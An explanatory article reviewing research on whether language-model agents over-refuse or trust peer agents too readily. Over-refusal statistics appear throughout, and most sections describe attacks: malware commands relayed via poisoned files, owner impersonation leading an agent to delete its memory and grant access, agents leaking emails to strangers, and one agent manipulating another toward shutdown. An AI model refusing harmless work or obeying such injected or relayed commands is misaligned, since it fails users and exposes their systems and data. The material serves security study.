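# Evidence that language-model agents are too credulous toward other agents

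## Two ways to misjudge another agent

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal, an email account or a payment account, over several steps. Developers now connect these agents to one another, so some of the messages an agent reads come from other agents. An agent can misjudge these messages in two ways. It can treat an honest message as hostile and hold up the work, or treat a hostile message as honest and do damage. Safety training gives some reason to expect the first error, and experiments on agents that work together give some reason to expect the second.

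Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a visit to a supplier and pay the deposit. One agent, called the orchestrator, divides the task among three others, called subagents. The first reads the supplier's website, the second handles the calendar and the third makes the payment. The supplier's own agent writes to propose a date and, a day later, writes again to give a new account number for the deposit.

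To the payment agent, every other agent in this example is a peer agent, meaning any agent that sends it messages, whether as an equal, a caller or a stranger. Its principals, the parties whose instructions it ought to follow, are the user, the company that operates the assistant and the model's developer. The orchestrator passes on the user's authority, but only for what the user requested, and the supplier's agent has no such authority to pass on. In the position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) attribute the harm that agents do to the gap between the authority an action exercises and the authority the user granted. The text that the payment agent reads does not include this grant, and subagents usually do not look for it. They carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and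 Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

Two kinds of attack come up throughout this literature, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction, such as a line planted on the supplier's website to make visiting agents send deposits elsewhere. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, such as writing malware. An attack can be both, but it doesn't have to be. The planted line is not a jailbreak, because paying a deposit is ordinary work that no safety training forbids, and a user can jailbreak a chatbot without any third party's text.

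### The over-suspicion hypothesis

The over-suspicion hypothesis is the claim that safety training gives models a low threshold for inferring malice, which they then apply to other agents. It has three premises:

1. Safety training penalises a model for missing malice.
2. The result is a low threshold: the model treats a request as hostile even when hostility is improbable. The visible symptom is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.
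3. The threshold applies to whoever is speaking, another agent included.

A common example of over-refusal is a model refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process because the question is worded like one about killing a snake. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this example and describes the usual tradeoff, in which training a model to reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject many more harmless prompts that look similar.

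Developers might hope to prevent this with correct labels, by training the model on look-alikes paired with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason why that can fall short. They examined gradients, which give the direction in which each training example moves the model's parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples all produced similar gradients, so their effects added up along a few directions. For a harmless look-alike, that accumulated gradient lined up better with the gradient of a refusal than with the gradient of the correct, helpful answer. The consequence follows from a short calculation. Let $m$ be the model's preference for refusing a harmless prompt $x$:

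$$m = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples changes $m$ by approximately

$$\eta \, \langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_{\text{harmful}} \rangle$$

where each $g$ is a gradient and the angle brackets measure alignment. If the harmful gradient aligns more with refusing than with helping, $m$ rises, although nobody labelled $x$ as harmful. So a low threshold does not require trainers who prefer needless refusals to missed malice. It can be a by-product of teaching refusal at all. The calculation is general, but the gradient measurements come from a single small model released in 2023, and examples that teach the model to help with look-alikes pull in the other direction.

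The measured rate of over-refusal in current models depends heavily on the test. The best-known earlier tests are XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts in alarming language, and the much larger OR-Bench. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran XSTest, the hard portion of OR-Bench and several newer sets on six production models in August 2026. Each model received each prompt once, with no earlier conversation, and a reply counted as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies both labelled it one. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

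| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Models have nearly stopped refusing the harmless prompts in XSTest. On FalseReject, a newer and more adversarial set of harmless prompts, even the most permissive models refuse about one in seven. People collected these prompts because models tend to refuse them, so the rates don't measure how often models refuse ordinary requests. Still, models in 2026 continue to refuse some harmless requests.

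The figures cover only the models' own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked a further 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Users encounter both kinds of refusal, but the classifier's blocks are poor evidence of the refusal threshold the model learned in training.

It is well established that models refuse harmless requests, but much less well established that they do so because they suspect the person asking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for refusing. Most models appealed mainly to ethics rather than to company policy or their own inability, which puts the fault on the requester. These refusals resemble suspicion but don't establish it, because the prompts really were harmful and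 a model can object to an act without judging the character of whoever proposed it.

Two of Jordan's side experiments suggest that refusals depended on what the model would hand over, not on suspicion of the asker. In one, he took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. For 263 of them, the model did not refuse the rewritten version in any of four attempts. In the other, he varied who would benefit from the request. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions with a prosocial beneficiary and 76.5% of the self-serving versions, a difference well within chance. If refusals reflected a guess about the asker's motives, the stated purpose should have affected the refusal rate.

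Training methods have also moved in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used in OpenAI's GPT-5, that rewards a model for safe and helpful output and no longer depends on judging the user's intent. This weakens the link between safety training and inferred malice, but it has not ended over-refusal at OpenAI, since the later GPT-5.6 Sol still refused a quarter of FalseReject prompts.

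A model that readily suspects whoever is speaking would be wary when the supplier's agent announces a new account number, but a model that reacts to dangerous-looking content would not, because the message contains none. Li and Zhao make the same point with a command to delete user 7731. Its text is innocuous, and whether it is harmful depends entirely on whether anyone with authority wanted the deletion.

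### The credulity hypothesis

An agent is credulous when it obeys, believes or relays another agent's message more readily than the evidence and the stakes warrant. The rival hypothesis is that language-model agents are credulous toward other agents, however they treat users. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would run malicious code at another agent's request and concluded that models "appear to apply different security policies" to agents than to humans.

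Under this hypothesis, models do over-refuse, but their threshold for refusing depends on who is speaking. The same model could refuse a third of OR-Bench-Hard when the prompts come from users and still run whatever command a subagent sends it. Better measurements of over-refusal therefore cannot decide between the two hypotheses. The relevant experiment holds the model and the request fixed and changes only the sender. Not all results of that kind favour credulity, since some researchers find that models refuse more often when the requester says it is an AI.

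### The price of each error

Whether an agent trusts its peers too much depends on how much harm distrust would do. An orchestrator that treats every subagent as an impostor will finish nothing, and an agent that occasionally accepts a bad meeting time isn't being foolish.

Call it a false alarm when an agent treats an honest message as hostile, and a miss when it treats a hostile message as honest. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is hostile, given everything the agent can see. If the agent treats the message as hostile, it errs with probability $1 - p$, so its expected cost is $(1 - p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If it treats the message as honest, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Suspicion is the cheaper course when the second quantity is larger than the first, which rearranges to

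$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is how large $p$ can get before the agent should stop. It depends only on the stakes, while the peer's trustworthiness affects $p$.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of the messages an agent receives are hostile and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The agent should then be suspicious when the probability that a message is hostile exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is odds of 1 to 20. Before the agent looks at a message, the odds are 1 to 99, so the message's features must be about five times as likely in a hostile message as in an honest one to justify suspicion. A sender address that doesn't match the supplier's is probably strong enough evidence, but an odd turn of phrase is not.

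If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The background rate of hostile messages, 1%, is already above that, so the agent should check by default, even with no sign of trouble, and skip the check only when the evidence favours honesty by at least about 10 to 1. At the same 1% rate, checking becomes the default once a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

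The same trust in a sender can be reasonable for a meeting request and reckless for a terminal command. A false appointment wastes an hour, but a command run with the user's permissions can erase files or let an intruder in. If an agent accepts any request that is less than 4.8% likely to be hostile, that threshold is sensible for its calendar but dangerous for its terminal. Under the rule, any single level of trust for every kind of action is therefore a mistake. According to *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which found that risk rose with trust between agents, current systems often assume a baseline of trust without modelling its strength or the limits of what it authorises.

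The derivation simplifies by assuming that a correct decision causes no loss and that suspicion prevents the whole loss from an attack. It also gives the agent only two options, but a real agent can refuse, ask the user, or confirm the new account number through a channel the supplier's agent doesn't control. An easy check makes a false alarm less harmful, which lowers the threshold for suspicion. If confirming a genuine message does a fifth as much harm as refusing it, the ratio of 20 to 1 becomes 100 to 1, and an agent facing 1% hostile messages does slightly better to confirm every message. The 1% can also change, because attackers who learn that agents accept a certain kind of request will send more requests of that kind.

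The rule also limits what an attack experiment can establish. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wanted. This rate measures misses, but a test made up entirely of hostile messages can't measure false alarms, so an agent that refused all contact with its peers would get a perfect score. To call an agent too credulous, we need some idea of how it treats honest messages and how much harm the requested action could do.

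### Obeying, believing and relaying

An agent can be credulous in three ways, by obeying a message, believing it or relaying it. In the case of the supplier's message about the new account number, the payment agent obeys if it sends the deposit to that account. It believes the message without obeying if it updates the supplier's record but pays no one, and the harm then comes when the next invoice is paid. The orchestrator relays the message if it forwards the new number to the payment agent, whether or not it has formed a view about the number.

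An agent can obey, believe or relay what another agent tells it, and it can be sound in one of these respects and weak in another. The case for expecting over-suspicion is strongest for obeying, because refusal training teaches a model not to carry out certain requests. That training gives much less reason to expect a model to doubt a false statement of fact, since a wrong account number looks like a right one. It gives hardly any reason to expect a model to hesitate before relaying a text, because summarising and forwarding are among the most ordinary things a language model does.

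Relaying also changes both sides of the threshold rule. The payment agent now receives from its own orchestrator a message it would have doubted from the supplier's agent, so its estimate of $p$ drops for no good reason. The loss from a miss also grows, since it includes whatever the recipients go on to do. If a forwarded message reaches ten agents, each of which stands to lose as much as the one in the example, the ratio of 20 to 1 becomes 200 to 1 and the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, below the background rate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes how attackers exploit relaying. A jailbroken agent embeds the attack in its normal output, and each agent that succumbs passes it on, so the attacker never needs access to the channels between them.

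### A high threshold or poor discrimination

An agent may accept a hostile message for either of two reasons. Its threshold for rejecting messages may be too high, so that it detects something wrong but goes ahead anyway. Or it may be poor at telling hostile messages from honest ones, whatever the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest work, so reducing both errors together requires better discrimination between the two kinds of message.

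A model's refusal rate can be a poor guide to how well it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The paper calls this third tier dual-use. It measures separation with Youden's J, the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use requests and 91.5% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.038. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.4% of the dual-use requests and none of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.004. These two models are at opposite ends of the panel by refusal rate,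 but neither separated the two classes. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, refusing 81.7% of the dual-use requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

J measures a model at one threshold, so J alone can't show whether a low score comes from poor discrimination or a badly placed threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.667 and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.234. Both refused every dual-use request, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. A lower threshold for refusal could also produce this result with no change in discrimination, because a model that already refuses every dangerous request can only add refusals of harmless ones. The change may instead come from a filter outside the model, since nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which is consistent with a filter that uses a few templates.

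The score also depends on how well the danger is disguised. The dual-use requests kept a legitimate research setting. When Weidener and colleagues instead compared the harmless requests with 15 openly harmful ones, the J of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922. An agent that spots crude attacks may therefore be almost unable to detect careful ones, which attackers are free to send.

A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily harder to exploit. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 open-weight models. If the models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7%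 of toxic ones, while both figures were under 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the 21 models are small and some date from 2023, so the lack of correlation may not hold among the largest current systems.

An agent can be too credulous and too suspicious at once. Li and Zhao describe their earlier experiments on models trained specifically to reject prompt injection. In a multi-step agent, these models failed at the first step on 47 to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model without that training. One of the trained models rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark, yet it deleted an account when retrieved text asked it to "as part of QA testing", and it complied with 78% of such attacks. The base model had refused the request. Raising the threshold at which such an agent rejects a request would let more attacks through, and lowering it would block even more harmless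 tasks.

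## Obeying instructions from another agent

If a model trusts other agents more than it trusts people, it should carry out some harmful commands from a peer that it would refuse from a user. *The Dark Side of LLMs*, by Lupinacci and colleagues at the University of Calabria, looks for such cases. In the later versions of the paper, all 18 models tested installed malware when another agent sent the command, but 17 of them also installed it when a user did. The experiment is good evidence that models obey harmful commands from peers, but much weaker evidence that they obey because the sender is a peer.

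### One command, three senders

Lupinacci and colleagues built three small applications that present agents with a command that installs malware and gives an outsider control of the machine. In the user condition, the user's own message contains the command, and the agent that receives it can run commands in a terminal. In the document condition, the user asks an innocent question and the agent searches a set of files for the answer. One file contains the command in text that a person wouldn't notice. In the peer condition, one agent reads the poisoned file and calls on another agent, which has the terminal and which the paper calls the "invoked agent".

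Each agent with a terminal had a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. All three prompts described a technical assistant that should work efficiently and securely. The attack counted as a success only if the malware ran and connected back to the attacker's machine. This criterion is demanding because a reply that merely sounds compliant doesn't meet it.

The attack came in six versions, combining three forms of the command with two wordings of the surrounding message. One wording looked irregular and stressed urgency, while the other made running the command a prerequisite for answering any question. Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable in a condition if the attack succeeded in at least one of up to 18 runs.

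By that standard, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable in the user condition, 15 in the document condition and all 18 in the peer condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted in the document condition, and Llama 4 also resisted in the user condition, but all three ran the command in the peer condition. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy, and that safety training mostly covers interactions between models and people.

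The attacks were also hard to notice. All 15 models that ran the command from the document still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to look for a problem. In terms of the threshold rule, this makes a miss more harmful, since nobody steps in to limit the damage.

### The gap shrank between versions

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reported quite different numbers. The table gives the share of models vulnerable in each condition, with the number of models in brackets.

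| Version | User | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (17 models) | 41.2% (7) | 52.9% (9) | 82.4% (14) |
| Later versions (18 models) | 94.4% (17) | 83.3% (15) | 100% (18) |

In July, peers got twice as many models to run the malware as users did. In the later versions, the gap between users and peers is less than 6 percentage points, or one model. Peers became slightly more successful, but the gap narrowed because the share of models vulnerable to users more than doubled.

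A difference in the instructions probably explains part of this. In the July version, the user condition included an instruction to judge whether the content was malicious. That instruction makes a model more likely to find malice, so the July comparison mixed its effect with the effect of the sender. The later system prompt for the user condition omits it. The list of models also changed between versions, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

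The July figures therefore don't show that models trust agents twice as much as they trust people. The gap between documents and peers held up better, falling from five models to three. Models seem somewhat more willing to run a command that another agent sends them than one they find in a file. That isn't surprising, because an agent is there to answer its caller's requests, whereas it only consults files.

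### Counting prompts instead of models

Calling a model vulnerable after one success makes sense for security, since an attacker can usually try again. It is a poor way to compare senders, because it pushes every score towards 100%. If each run succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that a model counts as vulnerable after $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Over 18 runs, a model that runs the malware 5% of the time has a 60% chance of running it at least once and so counting as vulnerable. At 10% the chance is 85%, and at 20% it is 98%. A model that obeyed users one time in five and peers nine times in ten would almost certainly get the same mark in both conditions. These figures assume independent runs. In practice, a model that resists a prompt once will tend to resist it again, so the true distortion is smaller, but it is still large enough that we can't infer much from "all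 18 models" about how readily any of them obeyed.

The paper's appendix has more useful data. It gives each model's result on each of the six prompts, or 108 results per condition. The table shows the totals, with separate totals for the four models that ran the command for the user on at most half of the prompts.

| Model | User | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
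| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The other 14 models | 74 of 84 | 61 of 84 | 70 of 84 |
| All 18 models | 80 of 108 (74%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Overall, the models ran the command 7 percentage points more often for a peer than for a user. The increase came entirely from four of the 18 models, which ran it on 6 of 24 prompts for the user and 18 of 24 for the peer. The other fourteen ran it slightly less often for the peer (83% of prompts) than for the user (88%), but they already obeyed the user so often that there was little room for an increase.

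This seems to strongly support the credulity hypothesis. The four models that were most careful with users dropped most of their caution when the command came through another agent. Choosing models for their low scores with users exaggerates the change, because some of those scores will be due to luck. But the same four ran the command from the document on only 2 of 24 prompts, so luck can't be the main reason they resisted.

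Almost the entire gap between peer and user comes from one of the attack's two wordings. With the irregular, urgent wording, the four careful models ran the command on 0 of 12 prompts from the user and 11 of 12 from the peer. With the other wording, they ran it on 6 of 12 from the user and 7 of 12 from the peer. Across all 18 models, the irregular wording succeeded more often through a peer (49 of 54, against 33 for the user), but the direction reversed with the other wording (39 of 54, against 47). A general trust in peers should have raised compliance under both wordings, which suggests a different explanation.

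The likely reason is that the invoked agent did not read the same text as the agent in the user condition. In the peer condition, the calling agent read the poisoned file, including the irregular wording that made the attack recognizable. In the example that Lupinacci and colleagues print, the caller then passed on only the command. When the irregular wording came from the user, the four careful models identified it as malicious on all 12 prompts. Once the caller had removed it, the invoked agent received a less suspicious message, so it could have been just as wary of peers as of users and still run the command more often.

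The peer condition also adds a step at which the attack can fail. If the calling agent ignores the poisoned file, the invoked agent never receives the command, so the failure isn't evidence of how that agent treats peers. This might explain why the other wording did worse through a peer, although the totals can't confirm it. Either way, the invoked agent didn't read the same message that the user sent, which the comparison requires.

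The appendix also gives some evidence on whether these agents fail to recognise an attack or recognise it and go ahead. In the user condition, Lupinacci and colleagues noted whether each model gave any sign that it had identified the command as malicious. Models did so in 33 of the 108 cases but still ran the command in 11 of them, spread over five models. In those 11 cases, the agent could tell that the command was hostile, but its threshold for stopping was too high. In the other 69 of the 80 cases where models ran the command, they gave no sign of having noticed anything. They may have noticed the danger without showing it, but failure to recognise the attack seems to be the more common problem here. Lupinacci and colleagues did not record recognition in the peer condition, where it would matter most for this question.

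### Trust or instructed deference

Even if both agents had read the same message, a higher rate of obedience to peers would have two possible explanations. The model might obey more readily because another AI system sent the message (trust in peers), or because its operator told it to do what callers ask (instructed deference).

The invoked agent's system prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. It therefore had an instruction from one of its principals to carry out callers' requests, and it could follow that instruction without any opinion about whether other agents are honest. In the supplier visit example, a payment agent whose operator has told it to make the payments the orchestrator requests will pay the wrong account for the same reason.

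Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents is the only factor that could explain their result, because the internal structure of each agent stayed the same across conditions. But the job description changed along with the sender. Let $R(s, j)$ be the rate at which a model runs a given command when the sender is $s$ and the job description is $j$. An "executor" is an agent whose prompt tells it to carry out the operations that others send, and an "assistant" has a general prompt. The difference between the peer and user conditions is then

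$$R(\text{peer, executor}) - R(\text{user, assistant})$$

which is the sum of two parts:

$$[R(\text{peer, executor}) - R(\text{user, executor})] + [R(\text{user, executor}) - R(\text{user, assistant})]$$

The first bracket is the effect of trust, because only the sender changes, and the second is the effect of instructed deference, because only the job changes. Separating them requires a condition in which a user sends the command to an executor, which the experiment lacks. The system prompt in the user condition did say that requests might contain commands, so the two job descriptions were fairly similar and the effect of deference may have been small.

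The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If models trust other AI systems, developers would need to train them on hostile messages from agents as well as from people. If models are following their job descriptions, an operator could considerably reduce the problem by rewriting those descriptions, for example to list the operations callers may request.

Lupinacci and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with other agents. Models ran a command that they had just identified as malicious, which the researchers suggest is because these models treat having a tool as permission to use it ("capability implies permission"). A small follow-up fits this idea. None of three models ran the malicious command when the invoked agent had only a tool for pinging other machines (checking whether they respond), but all three did when it had a more capable tool.

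This result supports giving agents narrow tools, but it isn't much evidence about how models reason, because an agent with only a ping tool may be willing to run the command but have no easy way to do it. If models do treat having a tool as permission to use it, they should be highly obedient to both users and peers, which is close to what the later versions of the paper found.

Being told to defer doesn't excuse the invoked agents either. Their prompt required them to work securely as well as to serve their callers, and installing a program that opens the machine to an outsider is not secure. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, because the possible damage is very large and checking with the user is easy.

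Models should obey peers less often than users, so the small gap between the two rates does not show that they treat peers correctly. A user has authority over their own machine and may run a foolish command on it. A calling agent has only the authority that the user passed on, and in the peer condition the user had only asked a question about a document. A model that obeys both about 80% of the time gives a peer's request the same weight as the user's own, which is too much even if the model has no special trust in other agents.

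Like other tests that contain only attacks, the experiment also can't measure how much useful work an agent would lose by refusing more of its callers' commands.

### Obedience and rank

If models defer to rank, an agent could become more obedient just because its prompt places it below the sender, as with a subagent and its orchestrator. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether a difference in rank changes what a model will agree to.

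Models played people in 14 kinds of unequal relationship, such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In each conversation, one agent made an unsafe request of the other, taken from a standard set of prompts that models ought to refuse. The requesting agent had the higher rank in one condition and the lower rank in the other. GPT-5 judged whether the responding agent had complied. The table gives the share of responses that it judged compliant.

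| Model | Requester has lower rank | Requester has higher rank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more often with a superior. The differences are only 2 to 4 percentage points, but the starting rates are low, so these are relative increases of 29% to 61%. If rank made no difference and the six results were independent, the chance of all six pointing this way would be 1 in 64. The true chance is somewhat higher because the models answered similar prompts, so their results aren't fully independent. Human annotators agreed with the judge in about 80% of the cases they checked. Judging errors that were equally common in both conditions would tend to hide a difference and could not create one.

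An agent trying to change the other's mind about an everyday topic also succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 points more often if it had the higher rank.

Unlike the malware experiment, this experiment changes the relationship between two agents while drawing on the same set of requests. It shows that a role description can make a model more compliant with no change in what the other agent is. That is some evidence for instructed deference, although nobody told these models to obey, and they had to infer from the roles that a teacher tends to do what a principal asks.

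Deference to rank changed refusal rates by only a few points, which is too small an effect to explain the malware results. Every model refused more than 88% of the requests even when a superior asked, whereas models in the malware experiment ran 81% of the prompts in the peer condition. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the role-playing models had no tools and only had to refuse in words, which is different from refusing to act. The requests also differed in severity, and some in the status experiment were as mild as asking for a dirty joke.

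The compliance may also be an effect of role-play, since a model playing a sous chef may be accurately imitating the sous chefs in its training text, who do as the head chef says. A subagent is not playing a person, and Vijjini and colleagues did not test agents that identified each other as AI systems. Their result makes it plausible that a subagent obeys partly because of its place in the hierarchy, but confirming this would require an experiment with real orchestrators and tools.

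### Live agents and people without authority

The models in the malware experiment all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of its three conditions on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models is a live trial from February 2026, which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, and access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted terminal. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

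The trial was meant to find out what can go wrong, so its case studies show that certain failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often they happen. The researchers kept changing their approach until something worked and did not document every failed attempt. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says its agents are not meant for several users at once.

Each agent had an owner who configured and controlled it. In the researchers' tests, agents often took instructions from non-owners as well. The two Claude agents, named Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them, and refused only a few of her requests. Another researcher told an agent named Ash that it had caused a problem and that time was short. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

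In both cases a human made the request, so neither is an example of trust between AI systems. But they suggest that an agent may obey its peers because it carries out requests from any stranger. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to agents lacking a reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. They write that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. If they are right, much of what looks like credulity toward other agents is a general failure to judge who has authority, and teaching models to be suspicious of AI systems in particular would not fix it.

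The agents did refuse some requests. An agent named Jarvis declined to give a non-owner the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but when the non-owner asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent it with the number still in it. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise. An agent also refused to post a disguised attack message for other agents to read, and resisted more than 14 variations of a related trick that used fake system settings. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly. These agents seem to have reacted to requests that looked wrong and missed harmful requests that looked ordinary, much as the careful models in the malware experiment resisted the irregular wording but ran the bare command.

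Impersonating the owner worked better than making a direct request. A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. Ash followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, and to give him administrative access.

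Ash could have recognised the researcher in the second channel by the same ID that exposed him in the first, but did not use the ID. A more suspicious agent would have done better, but an equally trusting agent would also have done better if its instructions had included the owner's ID. An agent that can choose its display name could attempt the same attack, and the recipient would have no better way to identify the sender than Ash had.

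Only a few of the cases involve one agent influencing another. In one, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules in a document the researcher could edit, and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes guided by Ash's reasons for refusing, until Ash complied in every case. One instruction led Ash to try to get another agent, Flux, to shut down by sending it manipulative emails. Ash also sent the link to the rules to another agent without being asked, and this kind of spreading makes relayed messages dangerous.

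Agents didn't always do what other agents asked. When a researcher pressed Ash to delete its whole memory file, another agent joined in and argued that Ash would still exist without its memory. Ash still refused, although it had already given in to the same researcher on several smaller demands. It could resist a peer when it treated the request as serious enough.

Doug and Mira also made each other more careful. A researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so conclusions about a model shouldn't rest on a single run. Later they read summaries of each other's work on Discord. Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. The research team found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

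On another occasion, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story. But they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor supposedly controlled, and each took the other's agreement as further confirmation. If the story had been true, the same procedure would have led both to trust the impostor.

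An agent that accepts a peer's judgement can become too suspicious as well as too obedient. Mira changed its mind about a person because Doug told it to. Doug had reasonable grounds, but a hostile agent could give the same kind of warning about an honest colleague, and an agent that believed the warning without checking it would start refusing legitimate work.

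## Relaying harmful messages through a network of agents

When agents forward a harmful message, as Ash did with the link to its rules in *Agents of Chaos*, the message can die out after a few steps or spread across the network. The outcome depends on how many other agents each one contacts and how often those agents comply. In several experiments, models forwarded harmful messages often enough to keep them spreading. But most of the measured rates come from small test networks, and some of the experiments measure something other than trust in peers.

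### How credulity affects the size of an outbreak

Suppose that each agent carrying a message sends it to $k$ others, and that each of those obeys the message and relays it with probability $p$. (In the threshold rule, $p$ was the probability that a message is hostile. Here it measures how readily agents comply.) Each carrier then produces, on average,

$$R = k \times p$$

new carriers. The first carrier leads to $R$ carriers in the next round, $R^2$ in the round after that, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first carrier, is

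$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

With $k = 4$ and $p = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.8 and the message reaches about 5 agents in all. If $p$ rises to 0.24, the expected total is 25. At $p = 0.3$, $R$ is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. The expected total is about 225 after 20 rounds and keeps growing until no new agents remain. Even at this $p$, about 60% of messages die out by chance, because the first few carriers may happen to contact only agents that refuse.

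A small change in credulity can therefore determine whether a harmful message spreads through the network or dies out. The tipping point is $p = 1/k$, or 25% when each carrier contacts four others. If each carrier posts the message on a forum that 100 agents read, the tipping point is 1%. An agent that refuses 98% of harmful messages would look safe when tested alone, but on such a forum $R$ would be 2.

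The model also gives the number of agents that a miss harms, which is an input to the threshold rule for relayed messages. With $R = 0.8$, an agent that accepts a hostile message starts a chain that harms five agents on average, including itself. An agent that considers only its own principal's losses will therefore check too little.

The model assumes that all agents are alike and that carriers keep finding agents that haven't seen the message. It also counts only agents that both obey the message and relay it, but a real agent may do one without the other.

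### Early demonstrations

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first showed this kind of spread with images, simulating up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that accepts both pictures and text. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its memory and asked the other about it. The researchers put a specially altered picture into one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents carried the picture and produced harmful text.

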